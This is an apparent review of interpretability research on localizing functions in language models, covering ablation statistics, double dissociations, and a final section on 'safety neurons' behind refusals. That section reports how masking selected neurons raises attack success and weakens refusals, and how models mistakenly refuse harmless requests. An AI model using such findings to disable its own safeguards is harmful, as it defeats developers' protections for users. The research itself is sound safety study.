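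In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions succeed through pathways a model doesn't normally use. In four models, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every normal test prompt. On a pronoun task, most successful directions trained in these altered models relied on the planted pathways. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject-verb agreement, but only in a search that deliberately excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. Checking whether units leave their normal range can miss pathways in which every unit stays within it.

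Localizers are less prone to this problem because they select units without using the model's output, so the selection cannot be optimized to exploit a dormant pathway. Patching or clamping the selected units may still activate one by accident. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching tests of circuits put models into states outside their normal range by design.

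### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located each fact with causal tracing, a sufficiency test. They first added noise to the name of the fact's subject so that the model could no longer answer. In one example, noise on "Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers. If restoring those layers brings the answer back, the layers presumably carry the fact.

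They then edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model state a falsehood. Contrary to expectation, edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13 in layer 6, the usual layer for editing, and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

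This result calls for some caution because the edits nearly always worked, with an average success score of 99% in layer 6, which left little variation to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained. It helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, which closely imitates the tracing procedure.

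Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. They conclude only that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Makelov and colleagues later proposed that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact, because the edit has almost the same effect as patching a single direction.

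Even if editing the units selected by a localizer changes the model's behaviour as intended, the behaviour may still depend mainly on other units. To rule this out, a researcher would at least have to show that equally strong edits to other units, both in the same layers and elsewhere, work less well.

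## Double dissociation in tests of reasoning, social and language-specific units

Most of the ablations described so far compare selected units with random ones. If ablating the selected units does more harm, they matter more than the average unit, but they may matter for everything the model does. Testing whether they serve one ability in particular requires a second task and a second set of units, selected for a different ability. Neuropsychologists have long compared patients in this way, looking for a pattern they call a dissociation.

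### Single and double dissociations

Suppose one localizer uses a social contrast to select units and another uses an arithmetic contrast. Some invented accuracies show the result a researcher would hope for.

| Units ablated | Social test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Social set | 60% | 78% |
| Arithmetic set | 77% | 55% |

Ablating the social set lowers the score on the social test by 20 points and on the arithmetic test by only 2. This is a single dissociation, and it may occur simply because the social test is more fragile, so that almost any damage shows up there first. A story with several characters gives a damaged model more chances to make an error than a short sum does.

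Ablating the arithmetic set lowers the arithmetic score by 25 points and the social score by 3. If the social test were simply more fragile, its score should have fallen more here too. This result therefore rules out that explanation and, together with the previous result, forms a double dissociation.

Reading down the columns also helps, because it compares the two ablations on the same test. On the social test, the model scores 60% with the social set ablated and 77% with the arithmetic set ablated. On the arithmetic test, it scores 78% with the social set ablated and 55% with the arithmetic set ablated. These comparisons don't depend on a point meaning the same on both tests, which is useful when the tests differ in difficulty or in how far the scores are above guessing.

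### Why the interaction needs its own test

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 10 points on a social test and by 6 on an arithmetic test, each with a standard error of 4. The first loss is significant (*p* = 0.01) and the second is not (*p* = 0.13), but this does not show that the ablation harms social reasoning and spares arithmetic. The two losses differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The *p* value for the difference is 0.48, so there is no real evidence that the ablation affects the two tests differently.

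Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often neuroscientists compare two effects by reporting only that one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference. They reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the difference in 78 of these and made the mistake in the other 79.

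With two sets of units and two tests, the quantity to test is the interaction. It is the loss on a set's own test minus the loss on the other test, summed over both sets. In the invented table, it is (20 − 2) + (25 − 3) = 40. If the interaction were zero, one test might still be more fragile than the other, but by the same amount under both ablations.

A positive interaction is necessary but not sufficient for a double dissociation. Suppose ablating the social set lowers the social score by 30 points and the arithmetic score by 5, while ablating the arithmetic set lowers the social score by 12 and the arithmetic score by 8. The interaction is (30 − 5) + (8 − 12) = 21, yet both ablations harm the social test more. Researchers therefore also have to check that both terms in the sum are positive, meaning that each ablation harms its matching test more than the other test.

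### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) showed that even a perfect dissociation can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles that engineers already understand. They simulated it transistor by transistor while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Somewhat under half of the lesions stopped all three games, and about as many made no difference. Of the remaining few hundred, some stopped only one game.

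If disabling one transistor in a chip stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation without noise. But neither transistor is dedicated to its game, because both belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding binary digits, that the games use in different ways. There is little reason to expect the transistor needed for Donkey Kong to be irrelevant to a game that wasn't tested.

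The dissociation is real, but researchers name the part after the tasks they chose. Better tasks would help. Comparing programs that need a certain kind of addition with otherwise similar programs that don't might well reveal a processor's adders. In a language model, units that seem to serve reasoning about false beliefs may do something more basic that false-belief questions require, such as tracking an object's location.

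### Reasoning and social units in ten models

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the arithmetic and false-belief localizers on ten instruction-tuned models and zeroed the top 1% of units from each. They tested the arithmetic units on MATH, which has 4,914 multiple-choice problems at five levels of difficulty. They tested the social units on ToMi, which has 620 short stories in which somebody moves an object. In 231 of the stories, a character misses the move and so has a false belief about where the object is, while in the other 389 the character sees it.

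They describe the results as mixed, with specialised reasoning units in three models and specialised social units in four. In a figure caption in the first version of the paper, they give a *p* value for each group and describe the plots as averages over the models in that group. The tests therefore seem to include only models that had already shown the effect. This would be circular analysis, but with models rather than units selected for the effect being tested.

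Suppose the selected units are no more important than random ones in any of the ten models, and the results differ only by chance. The best three models would still average about 1.07 standard deviations above zero, and an ordinary test on those three would find a significant effect in the expected direction about 40% of the time, instead of the usual 2.5%. Choosing the best three models could alone explain the result for the reasoning units, where *p* is only about 0.05. The result for the social units is harder to explain this way, because *p* is below 0.001.

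The paper also lists the scores of all ten models, which allow a fairer comparison. Their averages are as follows.

| Test | Intact | Selected units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| ToMi, false belief | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ToMi, true belief | 68.1% | 69.0% | 66.4% |

Ablating the selected units lowered scores more than ablating random units did, by 1.4 points on MATH and 2.9 points on false-belief questions. Paired *t* tests over the ten models give *p* values of about 0.2 and 0.5, so neither difference is statistically significant.

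The results for individual models add little support. A counterpart of the brain's multiple demand network should matter more as problems get harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues see this pattern in three models, including Phi-3.5-mini, which shows by far the largest effect. But Phi's accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest problems and by less than 5 on the hardest. The intact model scored only 32% on the hardest problems, where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that the units matter less for hard problems, but it doesn't show that they matter more.

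On false-belief questions, Qwen2.5-3B showed a large effect in the opposite direction from the one expected. Ablating random units lowered its accuracy from 82% to 47%, while ablating its social units lowered it only to 77%. Excluding this model raises the average difference to 6.6 points and makes it clearly significant, but excluding a model because of its result would repeat the original problem. When the researchers ablated 2% of units, the models diverged further. Mistral-7B lost 39 points without its social units and 13 without random ones, whereas Qwen2.5-7B lost 8 points without its social units and 38 without random ones.

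Scores on false-belief questions can also fall because a model changes its default answer. The correct answer is the object's old location if the character missed the move and the new location if the character saw it. A model that always names the new location would therefore score 0% on false-belief questions and 100% on true-belief questions. Phi-3.5-mini shifted toward this pattern after ablation. It initially scored 51% on false beliefs and 86% on true beliefs. Removing its social units changed these scores to 18% and 98%, and removing random units instead changed them to 18% and 97%. Because the two ablations had nearly the same effect, the results give little evidence of a specific loss of social reasoning.

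AlKhamissi and colleagues tested each set of units only on its own benchmark, so even a strong effect in all ten models would not have shown a dissociation between reasoning and social inference.

### Arithmetic units on social tasks

Jamaa and colleagues extended this work by testing the arithmetic units on social tasks. They used the same two localizers on 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They added two social benchmarks, one with more elaborate stories and one with conversations that people join and leave, and two benchmarks with images.

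Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the control ablations on any of the benchmarks. The controls were a random 1% of units, drawn 15 times, and the "bottom" 1%. On MATH, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top units or random ones, even though Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active during the task.

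However, that description doesn't match how they selected the bottom units, which are the ones with the lowest *t* values. A unit with a strongly negative *t* responds reliably more strongly to the control condition, which for the arithmetic localizer is easy sums. A unit that shows no reliable difference between the conditions has a *t* near zero and sits in the middle of the ranking. The bottom units are therefore the top units of the reverse contrast. They may be very active, so it is much less surprising that a model needs them for mathematics.

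Even the distinction between top and bottom may be partly arbitrary, because the paper's formulas use signed activations. Reversing the sign of a number in the residual stream, along with the signs of all the weights that write or read it, would leave the model's text unchanged, but a *t* of 8 would become −8 and the unit would move from the top of the list to the bottom.

The comparison across tasks was also evidence against the localizers. Ablating the arithmetic units lowered accuracy on each of the three social benchmarks more than ablating the social units did.

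| Units ablated | Social benchmarks | Mathematical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| From the false-belief contrast | No significant difference from random units | Not reported |
| From the arithmetic contrast | More harm than the social units | No significant difference from random units |

The interaction cannot be computed because one cell is missing. But the left-hand column is already inconsistent with a double dissociation between the two sets, because disrupting the social units should have done more harm there than disrupting the other set, and it did less.

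This does not mean that arithmetic units contribute to social reasoning. The false-belief localizer has only ten stories per condition, so its list of social units is noisier and probably closer to a random sample. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' models, the arithmetic units also clustered in certain layers, unlike the social units, and concentrated damage may be harder to compensate for. The scoring could also contribute, because Jamaa and colleagues had the models write the letter of the chosen answer, and a model too damaged to follow that instruction would fail every benchmark. The results count against these two localizers, but they are weak evidence about whether a model has separate mechanisms for social reasoning that a better method could find.

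### Shared units for beliefs and implied meaning

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to improve the method with 1,400 new stories. They asked a different question, which was whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony). They call shared mechanisms functional integration and separate mechanisms functional specialization. Brain imaging evidence suggests that people's theory of mind network also contributes to understanding non-literal language.

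They ran eight localizers on 20 models and tested each model on 19 to 24 datasets on which it had beaten chance. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units with *t* values near zero. These units are a better control than the previous study's bottom units because they respond about equally to both conditions of the contrast. The researchers then combined all models and localizers in one regression. Each estimate has a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the regression's assumptions hold.

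| Effect of ablating the social units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra loss on theory of mind, compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Loss on pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra loss on pragmatics, compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on general language tasks | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatics minus loss on general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

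This is better evidence of a causal effect than either earlier study found, but the effect is small. If the coefficients are in log-odds, as is normal for this kind of regression, a loss of 0.25 lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to about 54%, and a loss of 0.06 lowers it to 58.5%. Ablating indifferent units did about three quarters as much harm to theory of mind, so most of the harm does not depend on which units the localizer selected.

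The last two rows illustrate the problem that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues described. The loss on pragmatics is clearly above zero and the loss on general language is not, which Tsvilodub and colleagues count as a successful prediction. But they used only two language benchmarks, and the interval for language is so wide that the true loss could exceed the loss on theory of mind. They also tested the difference between pragmatics and language, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The units may therefore be no more important for pragmatics than for language in general.

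Disabling the selected units hurt performance more than disabling control units only when the localizer was built from stories about beliefs and desires or from money games. Tsvilodub and colleagues call it puzzling that the localizer built from ironic and deceptive remarks had no such effect, although its material is the closest to pragmatics.

They also tested two tasks that need no social reasoning. Ablating the social units had little consistent effect on solving analogies, but it harmed entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where as a text describes a series of changes, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Many false-belief questions require this kind of tracking. Like the adders in the microprocessor, some of the "theory of mind units" may therefore be general-purpose parts named after the task used to find them.

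Functional integration would be evidence against separate networks for theory of mind and pragmatics, but one social network could still serve both, as may happen in humans. To show that such a network exists, researchers would have to separate it from general language and from non-social tracking, and these experiments did neither. In the behavioural results, accuracy on theory of mind and accuracy on pragmatics had a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models. Theory of mind accuracy also predicted pragmatics accuracy better than general language ability did, even after controlling for model size. Shared machinery would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if both tasks depended on some other ability, such as entity tracking.

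### Dissociations among 46 tasks

The strongest evidence for separate reasoning systems comes from Han and colleagues, who ranked MLP neurons by importance as well as selectivity instead of using an ordinary localizer. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons. They then patched those neurons with their values from the other half of each minimal pair and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the other 45 tasks.

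| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Performance on each domain's tasks also fell more with the loss of that domain's neurons than with the loss of other neurons. This is a double dissociation, at least on average over the other domains. Disrupting language neurons led to grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely sound, while disrupting physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

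Han and colleagues report an average loss of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be about 19%, still much more than the loss across domains. The social neurons show the weakest effect.

Some of the harm within domains probably comes from tasks that are nearly the same. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun matches "this" or "these", and eight of the formal tasks are sums or products written in digits or in words. Neurons selected for one such task would probably matter for another even if the domain had no common network. But mathematics shared many more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning, even though mathematics and code tasks look quite different.

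The models in this study could reason almost normally without their language neurons, although AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a model without its language units to fail every task posed in words. The two sets of units are not comparable, because this study selected its neurons with minimal pairs, which leave out any neuron that responds the same way to both versions of a sentence. The selected neurons help the models choose the right word form, but the models can apparently still read a question without them.

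It is not clear why this method succeeded where the localizers mostly failed. The models were larger, the pairs were better matched, and the units were neurons instead of block outputs. The method of disruption is probably not the reason, because setting neurons to zero or to their averages gave similar results. Running an ordinary localizer on the same neurons and tasks would show how much the result depends on the ranking.

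### Chinese and English units

Two human languages are convenient to test because researchers can use translations of the same sentences and measure the same thing in both. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* describes such a test in 17 models. Using 32 sentences in each language, the researchers ranked neurons for Chinese and for English by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much the model's predictions depend on a neuron. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 12 further sentences in each language.

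A set's selectivity is the increase in prediction error for its own language minus the increase for the other language. The interaction is the sum of the two sets' selectivities. The pattern varies across these four models.

| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
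| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |

The interaction and Chinese selectivity were significantly positive in all 17 models. English selectivity was significantly positive in only five, so only those five show a full double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English on average, but Chinese selectivity was large enough to keep the interaction, which is the sum of the two selectivities, positive. With only 12 test sentences per language, a different sample might change which models show a double dissociation.

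The result also depends on how neurons are ranked. In nine of the models, the researchers re-ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages, which is closer to what a localizer does. Chinese selectivity and English selectivity were then each significant in seven of the nine models, so the asymmetry disappeared, although the paper describes it as reversed. At least five of the nine models must have passed both tests, a higher proportion than the five of 17 with the first ranking. The two rankings need not agree, since a selective neuron may not be an important one.

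*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* applies similar reasoning to English, Chinese and French in six models, but measures how well the models predict the brain activity of native speakers listening to a story. The researchers zeroed weights that were important for all three languages or especially important for one. Zeroing the top 1% of the shared weights lowered the correlation with brain activity by 60%. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, which means the model could no longer predict text. The researchers acknowledge that the weaker prediction of brain activity may reflect this general damage.

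Zeroing the weights for a single language had smaller, more selective effects. In the paper's detailed example, predictions worsened most for speakers of the matching language. The separation was partial, because the English and French lesions both affected English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers. Like the Chinese and English ablations, this result suggests that the parts of a model that matter for different languages overlap to varying degrees.

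The brain maps in this study are weaker evidence for language-specific areas. The researchers rescaled each lesion's map to the same range, then looked for places where one lesion had a larger effect than the other two. Rescaling removes differences in the lesions' overall strength, and one of the three maps will have the highest value at almost every point in the brain, even if the differences are noise. Averaging over six models reduces this problem, but a test of the interaction between lesion and listeners' language would address it directly.

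## Safety-selective units

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. Since 2024, several groups have searched for the units that cause these refusals, mostly among MLP neurons, and have named the units they found "safety neurons". The name has the same weakness as "theory of mind units", because a unit can respond more strongly to harmful requests for reasons other than driving the refusal.

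### Three ways to look for safety neurons

The method most like a brain localizer contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, recorded MLP neurons at the last token of 200 harmful prompts and 200 everyday instructions, and computed the same Welch's *t* as the language localizer:

t = (M_harmful − M_harmless) / √(s²_harmful/200 + s²_harmless/200)

M and s are again a neuron's average and standard deviation, but of signed activations instead of absolute values.

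Much of this research goes back to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, who contrasted two models instead of two kinds of prompt. The first model could already follow instructions, so it was not a raw base model. The second was the same model after extra training that taught it to prefer harmless replies. Both models processed the same prompts and replies, and each neuron received a change score:

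change score = √(average over tokens of (activation after safety training − activation before)²)

Scoring neurons by how much their activation changed with the extra training is more like scanning people before and after a course than like running a localizer. The score has no control condition, because all the prompts came from a dataset for harmlessness training. A neuron would score just as high if its activation had shifted equally on requests for recipes. The score is also biased toward neurons with large activations, because the extra training multiplied each neuron's activation by a learned factor. A factor of 1.1 changes an activation of 40 by 4, but an activation of 0.4 by only 0.04.

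A third method uses the weights of a linear probe. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, took each neuron's highest activation h in a prompt and trained one probe per layer to recognise harmful prompts:

P(harmful) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here σ converts the sum into a probability. They then standardised the weights within the layer,

zᵢ = (wᵢ − average weight) / standard deviation of the weights

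and kept the neurons with unusually large positive weights. This is closer to decoding than to a localizer, and it can select a neuron that does not respond to harm. Suppose neuron A carries a harm signal plus some unrelated fluctuation, and neuron B carries only the same fluctuation with the opposite sign. Adding A and B recovers the signal, so a probe can give both the same positive weight, although B has a contrast of zero. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection. When neurons far outnumber prompts, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well.

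### Alarming words, harm and refusal

A contrast between harmful requests and everyday instructions would select a neuron that responds to alarming words such as "kill", one that responds to requests that are really harmful, and one that responds whenever the model is about to refuse. It would select all three because harmful requests usually contain alarming words and the model usually refuses them.

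To separate the three, researchers need harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" Models refuse some of these by mistake, and they answer some harmful requests. Requests can therefore be sorted into a 2×2 design by whether they are harmful and whether the model refused them. The table shows each imaginary neuron's activation in the four cells and for everyday instructions.

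| Neuron responds to | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless but alarming, refused | Harmless but alarming, answered | Everyday, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual contrast compares only the first and last columns, where the three neurons respond identically. Within the 2×2 design, the harm neuron's response differs between harmful and harmless requests but not between refusals and answers, while the refusal neuron shows the opposite pattern. The word neuron shows neither difference, but responds more in all four cells than to everyday instructions.

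Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recognised part of this problem in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a study of ten models that accept both images and text. They warned that a probe trained to separate harmful from safe prompts may learn topics such as weapons, so they labelled each example by what the model did. But they kept only harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. Harm and refusal are still perfectly correlated in these examples, so the new labels separate nearly the same two groups as the old ones. A third group, harmless requests that were refused, was also available, since the models refused 4% to 42% of harmless questions that came with a harmful image.

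None of the searches for safety neurons described here uses all four combinations of harmful or harmless request and refusal or compliance. Even a search that did could mistake a neuron that carries the model's own judgement of harm for a refusal neuron. Researchers label the requests, and the model may judge them differently. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because it misjudges the request as harmful, and a neuron that carries that judgement would be active when it refuses. Sampling several replies to the same prompt does not help, because a neuron recorded at the end of the prompt has the same value whichever reply follows. A better test would be to ask the model to judge requests without answering them, then alter the neuron and see whether the judgements or the refusals change.

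### What statistical certification adds

Zhao and colleagues describe the neurons that Tripwire selects as "statistically certified". They kept neurons that responded more strongly to harmful prompts and held the false discovery rate at 5%, which should exclude most chance findings.

A bigger problem than chance was that almost every neuron distinguishes the two sets of prompts, which Zhao and colleagues give as their reason for also imposing a quota of, for example, 1,000 or 2,500 neurons. If nearly every neuron passes, the corrected threshold is close to a *t* of 2. With 200 prompts per condition, this is a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations. If we repeatedly picked one prompt at random from each set, a neuron at that threshold would be more active for the harmful prompt about 56% of the time. The quota keeps the neurons with the highest percentages, and it excludes far more neurons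 than the threshold does.

A second filter removes neurons that also respond to ordinary exam questions. For each neuron, it computes

ρ = (M_exam − M_harmless) / (M_harmful − M_harmless)

and excludes the neuron if ρ is above 0.5. A neuron that averages 1 for everyday instructions, 5 for harmful prompts and 4 for exam questions has a ρ of 0.75, so the filter removes it. This is a useful extra control condition, but exam questions rarely sound alarming, so a neuron that responds to alarming words would usually pass.

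The researchers then held the selected neurons at their average values for harmful prompts, to make the model refuse. With 2,500 neurons held in Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate (the share of attempts to obtain a harmful answer that succeed) fell from 33.1% to 0.3%. Refusals of ordinary questions rose from 0% to 31.3%, and the quality score for the model's answers fell from 6.60 to 4.85. The selected neurons therefore seem able to trigger refusal even for ordinary questions.

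The comparison with other neurons is weaker. Zhao and colleagues compared the Tripwire selections with neurons chosen by a probe, and found that the Tripwire selections did less damage to ordinary answers for similar protection. But every probe selection was larger than the Tripwire selections for the same model, so some of the extra damage may come from altering more neurons. The comparison also included no random neurons. A low attack success rate can come from general damage as well as from refusal, because a model that writes nonsense also gives no harmful answers.

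### Evidence that the neurons are specific to safety

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) test specificity better in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. They scored each neuron's importance by multiplying its average activation by the length of its output weight vector, ignoring the sign. In each layer, they selected the top 3% of neurons for harmful requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3% for harmless inputs. They masked the selected neurons that remained in Qwen3-VL-8B and compared the effect with that of masking random neurons from the same layers.

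| Neurons masked | Attack success, harm mainly in image | Attack success, harm mainly in text | Multilingual maths | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Selected | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

Masking the selected neurons made the model much less safe, but its general scores were about the same as after masking random neurons. The random neurons came from the same layers, so depth cannot explain the difference. They did not match the selected neurons in activation size, but if activation size alone were responsible, the general scores should have fallen too.

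Some of this specificity comes from the selection, which had already excluded the neurons most important for harmless inputs. The result is also a single dissociation, so safety may be easier to disrupt than other abilities. Masking a second set of neurons, such as one selected for mathematics, would test this. Masking any of the three imaginary neurons could also produce this result, since a model that no longer detects alarming words may stop refusing.

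Li, Zhang and colleagues found an even smaller set, averaging 88 neurons per model out of roughly a million. Each neuron had to affect the model's tendency to refuse much more than a typical neuron among 300 controls. Disrupting the whole set lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find it and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection of requests. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results.

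The researchers measured refusals both by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by asking another model to judge each reply. In some models, the judged refusals fell by less than a tenth as much as the stock phrases did. Those models mostly went on refusing in other words, so the selected neurons mainly supported the usual wording of a refusal.

### Adding safety to a model that lacks it

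Whereas masking tests necessity, Chen, Wang and colleagues tested something closer to sufficiency by patching activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one while it wrote its replies. Patching the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, 3% to 6% of the total, made the replies much safer, while patching equally many random neurons from the same layers had no effect. But the random neurons had changed less during safety training, so patching them altered the model less and was bound to have a weaker effect.

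The researchers report that patching recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, but the share is smaller when measured from the score before patching. In their main test, a separate model rated the replies, giving safer ones lower scores. Gemma scored −8.2 before patching, −12.6 after it and −13.6 with full safety training. The patched score is 93% of the score with full safety training, but patching supplied only 81% of the improvement from −8.2 to −13.6. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, patching supplied 71% to 82% of the improvement in the three models.

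Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights instead of activations from parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then ran the second model on its own. Their largest experiment used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. They chose 100 harmless requests in a similar way, to capture mistaken refusals.

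| Weights transplanted | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Transplanting the MLP weights was enough to restore more than half of the missing refusals. It also made the model refuse many harmless requests, so the transplant did not isolate an ability to recognise harm. The second column overstates how often this would happen in normal use, because the harmless requests in the test were likely to provoke mistaken refusals.

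Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on MLP weights, especially those in layers 8 to 11. The number of transplanted weights may explain much of the MLP result. The MLPs in this architecture contain about seven times as many weights as the attention layers, and transplanting them produced about seven and a half times as many refusals. The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is also limited. They produced 13 refusals, the most of any of the seven four-layer blocks, but the next best block produced 11. The second half of the network also produced more refusals than the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. In smaller experiments, layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches for the best block, but in one search no block produced any refusals, so a tie-break decided the ranking.

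A block's contribution also depends on which others are present, so a ranking of single blocks is not enough to predict the effect of a combination. Layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals alone and layers 16–19 at most 7, but together they produced 29. Adding blocks one at a time raised the total to 64 with six blocks, and adding the seventh lowered it to 61.

### Whether safety has a separate home

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety has no separate place in a model. They subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their safety-trained versions and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions belong to safety, later training on mathematics should mostly avoid them, and training that makes a model less safe should not. For a later weight change Δ, they measured

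share kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where P keeps only the part of Δ that lies along the chosen directions. The share was about the same for harmful training as for mathematics, and about the same as for random directions.

Changes along the chosen directions had larger effects than equally large changes along random directions, but they amplified both mathematical skill and harmfulness. When Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter the harmful part out of a mixed weight change, mathematical skill fell along with harmfulness. They conclude that these directions matter for learning in general.

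They also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. This is consistent with Tripwire, where nearly every neuron responds differently to the two, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages. Similarly, two groups of people can both vary in height and weight while one group is taller on average.

Another objection is that different data lead to different safety neurons. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods on ten collections of harmful prompts. It measured overlap as the number of components selected with all ten collections, divided by the number selected with at least one. For a method that selects neurons, the overlap was 0.48 to 0.62 in four models. It fell to 0.14 to 0.19 after the researchers removed neurons that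 also matter for everyday instructions. They could not reproduce a fourth method, which looks for whole layers.

These figures make the disagreement look greater than it is, because all ten selections must agree. If each selection independently included 95% of a common pool of neurons, the overlap would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An overlap of 0.17 would correspond to selections that each included about 84% of the pool. The choice of prompts clearly matters, though. In one model, the overlap fell by 3.3% when the last prompt collection added came from the same source as eight of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source. Li, Su and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency and do not deny that the methods can work in particular settings.

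Safety and helpfulness also share neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues applied their change score to models trained for other goals and found that the neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated. The score tends to be higher for neurons with large activations, which could contribute to this correlation, but that should also have raised the correlations with reasoning, which were much lower. Patching about 15,000 shared neurons with activations from the helpfulness-trained model made replies more helpful and less safe, and the reverse patch had the opposite effects. The two goals apparently require different activity from the same neurons. *NeuronTune* (2025) reports 64 to 104 neurons that matter for both safety and general ability. That number grows as either selection gets larger, as it would even if the two selections were unrelated.

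Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) find a cleaner separation in *SafeSeek*. They report that safety depends on a circuit with about 3% of attention heads and 0.8% of neurons, and that the rest of the model keeps 92% of its general ability. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' result, because a trained model may rely on a few neurons to refuse even if later training on any subject changes weights in the same directions. The masking experiments support the claim about neurons but provide little evidence about how later training changes the weights.

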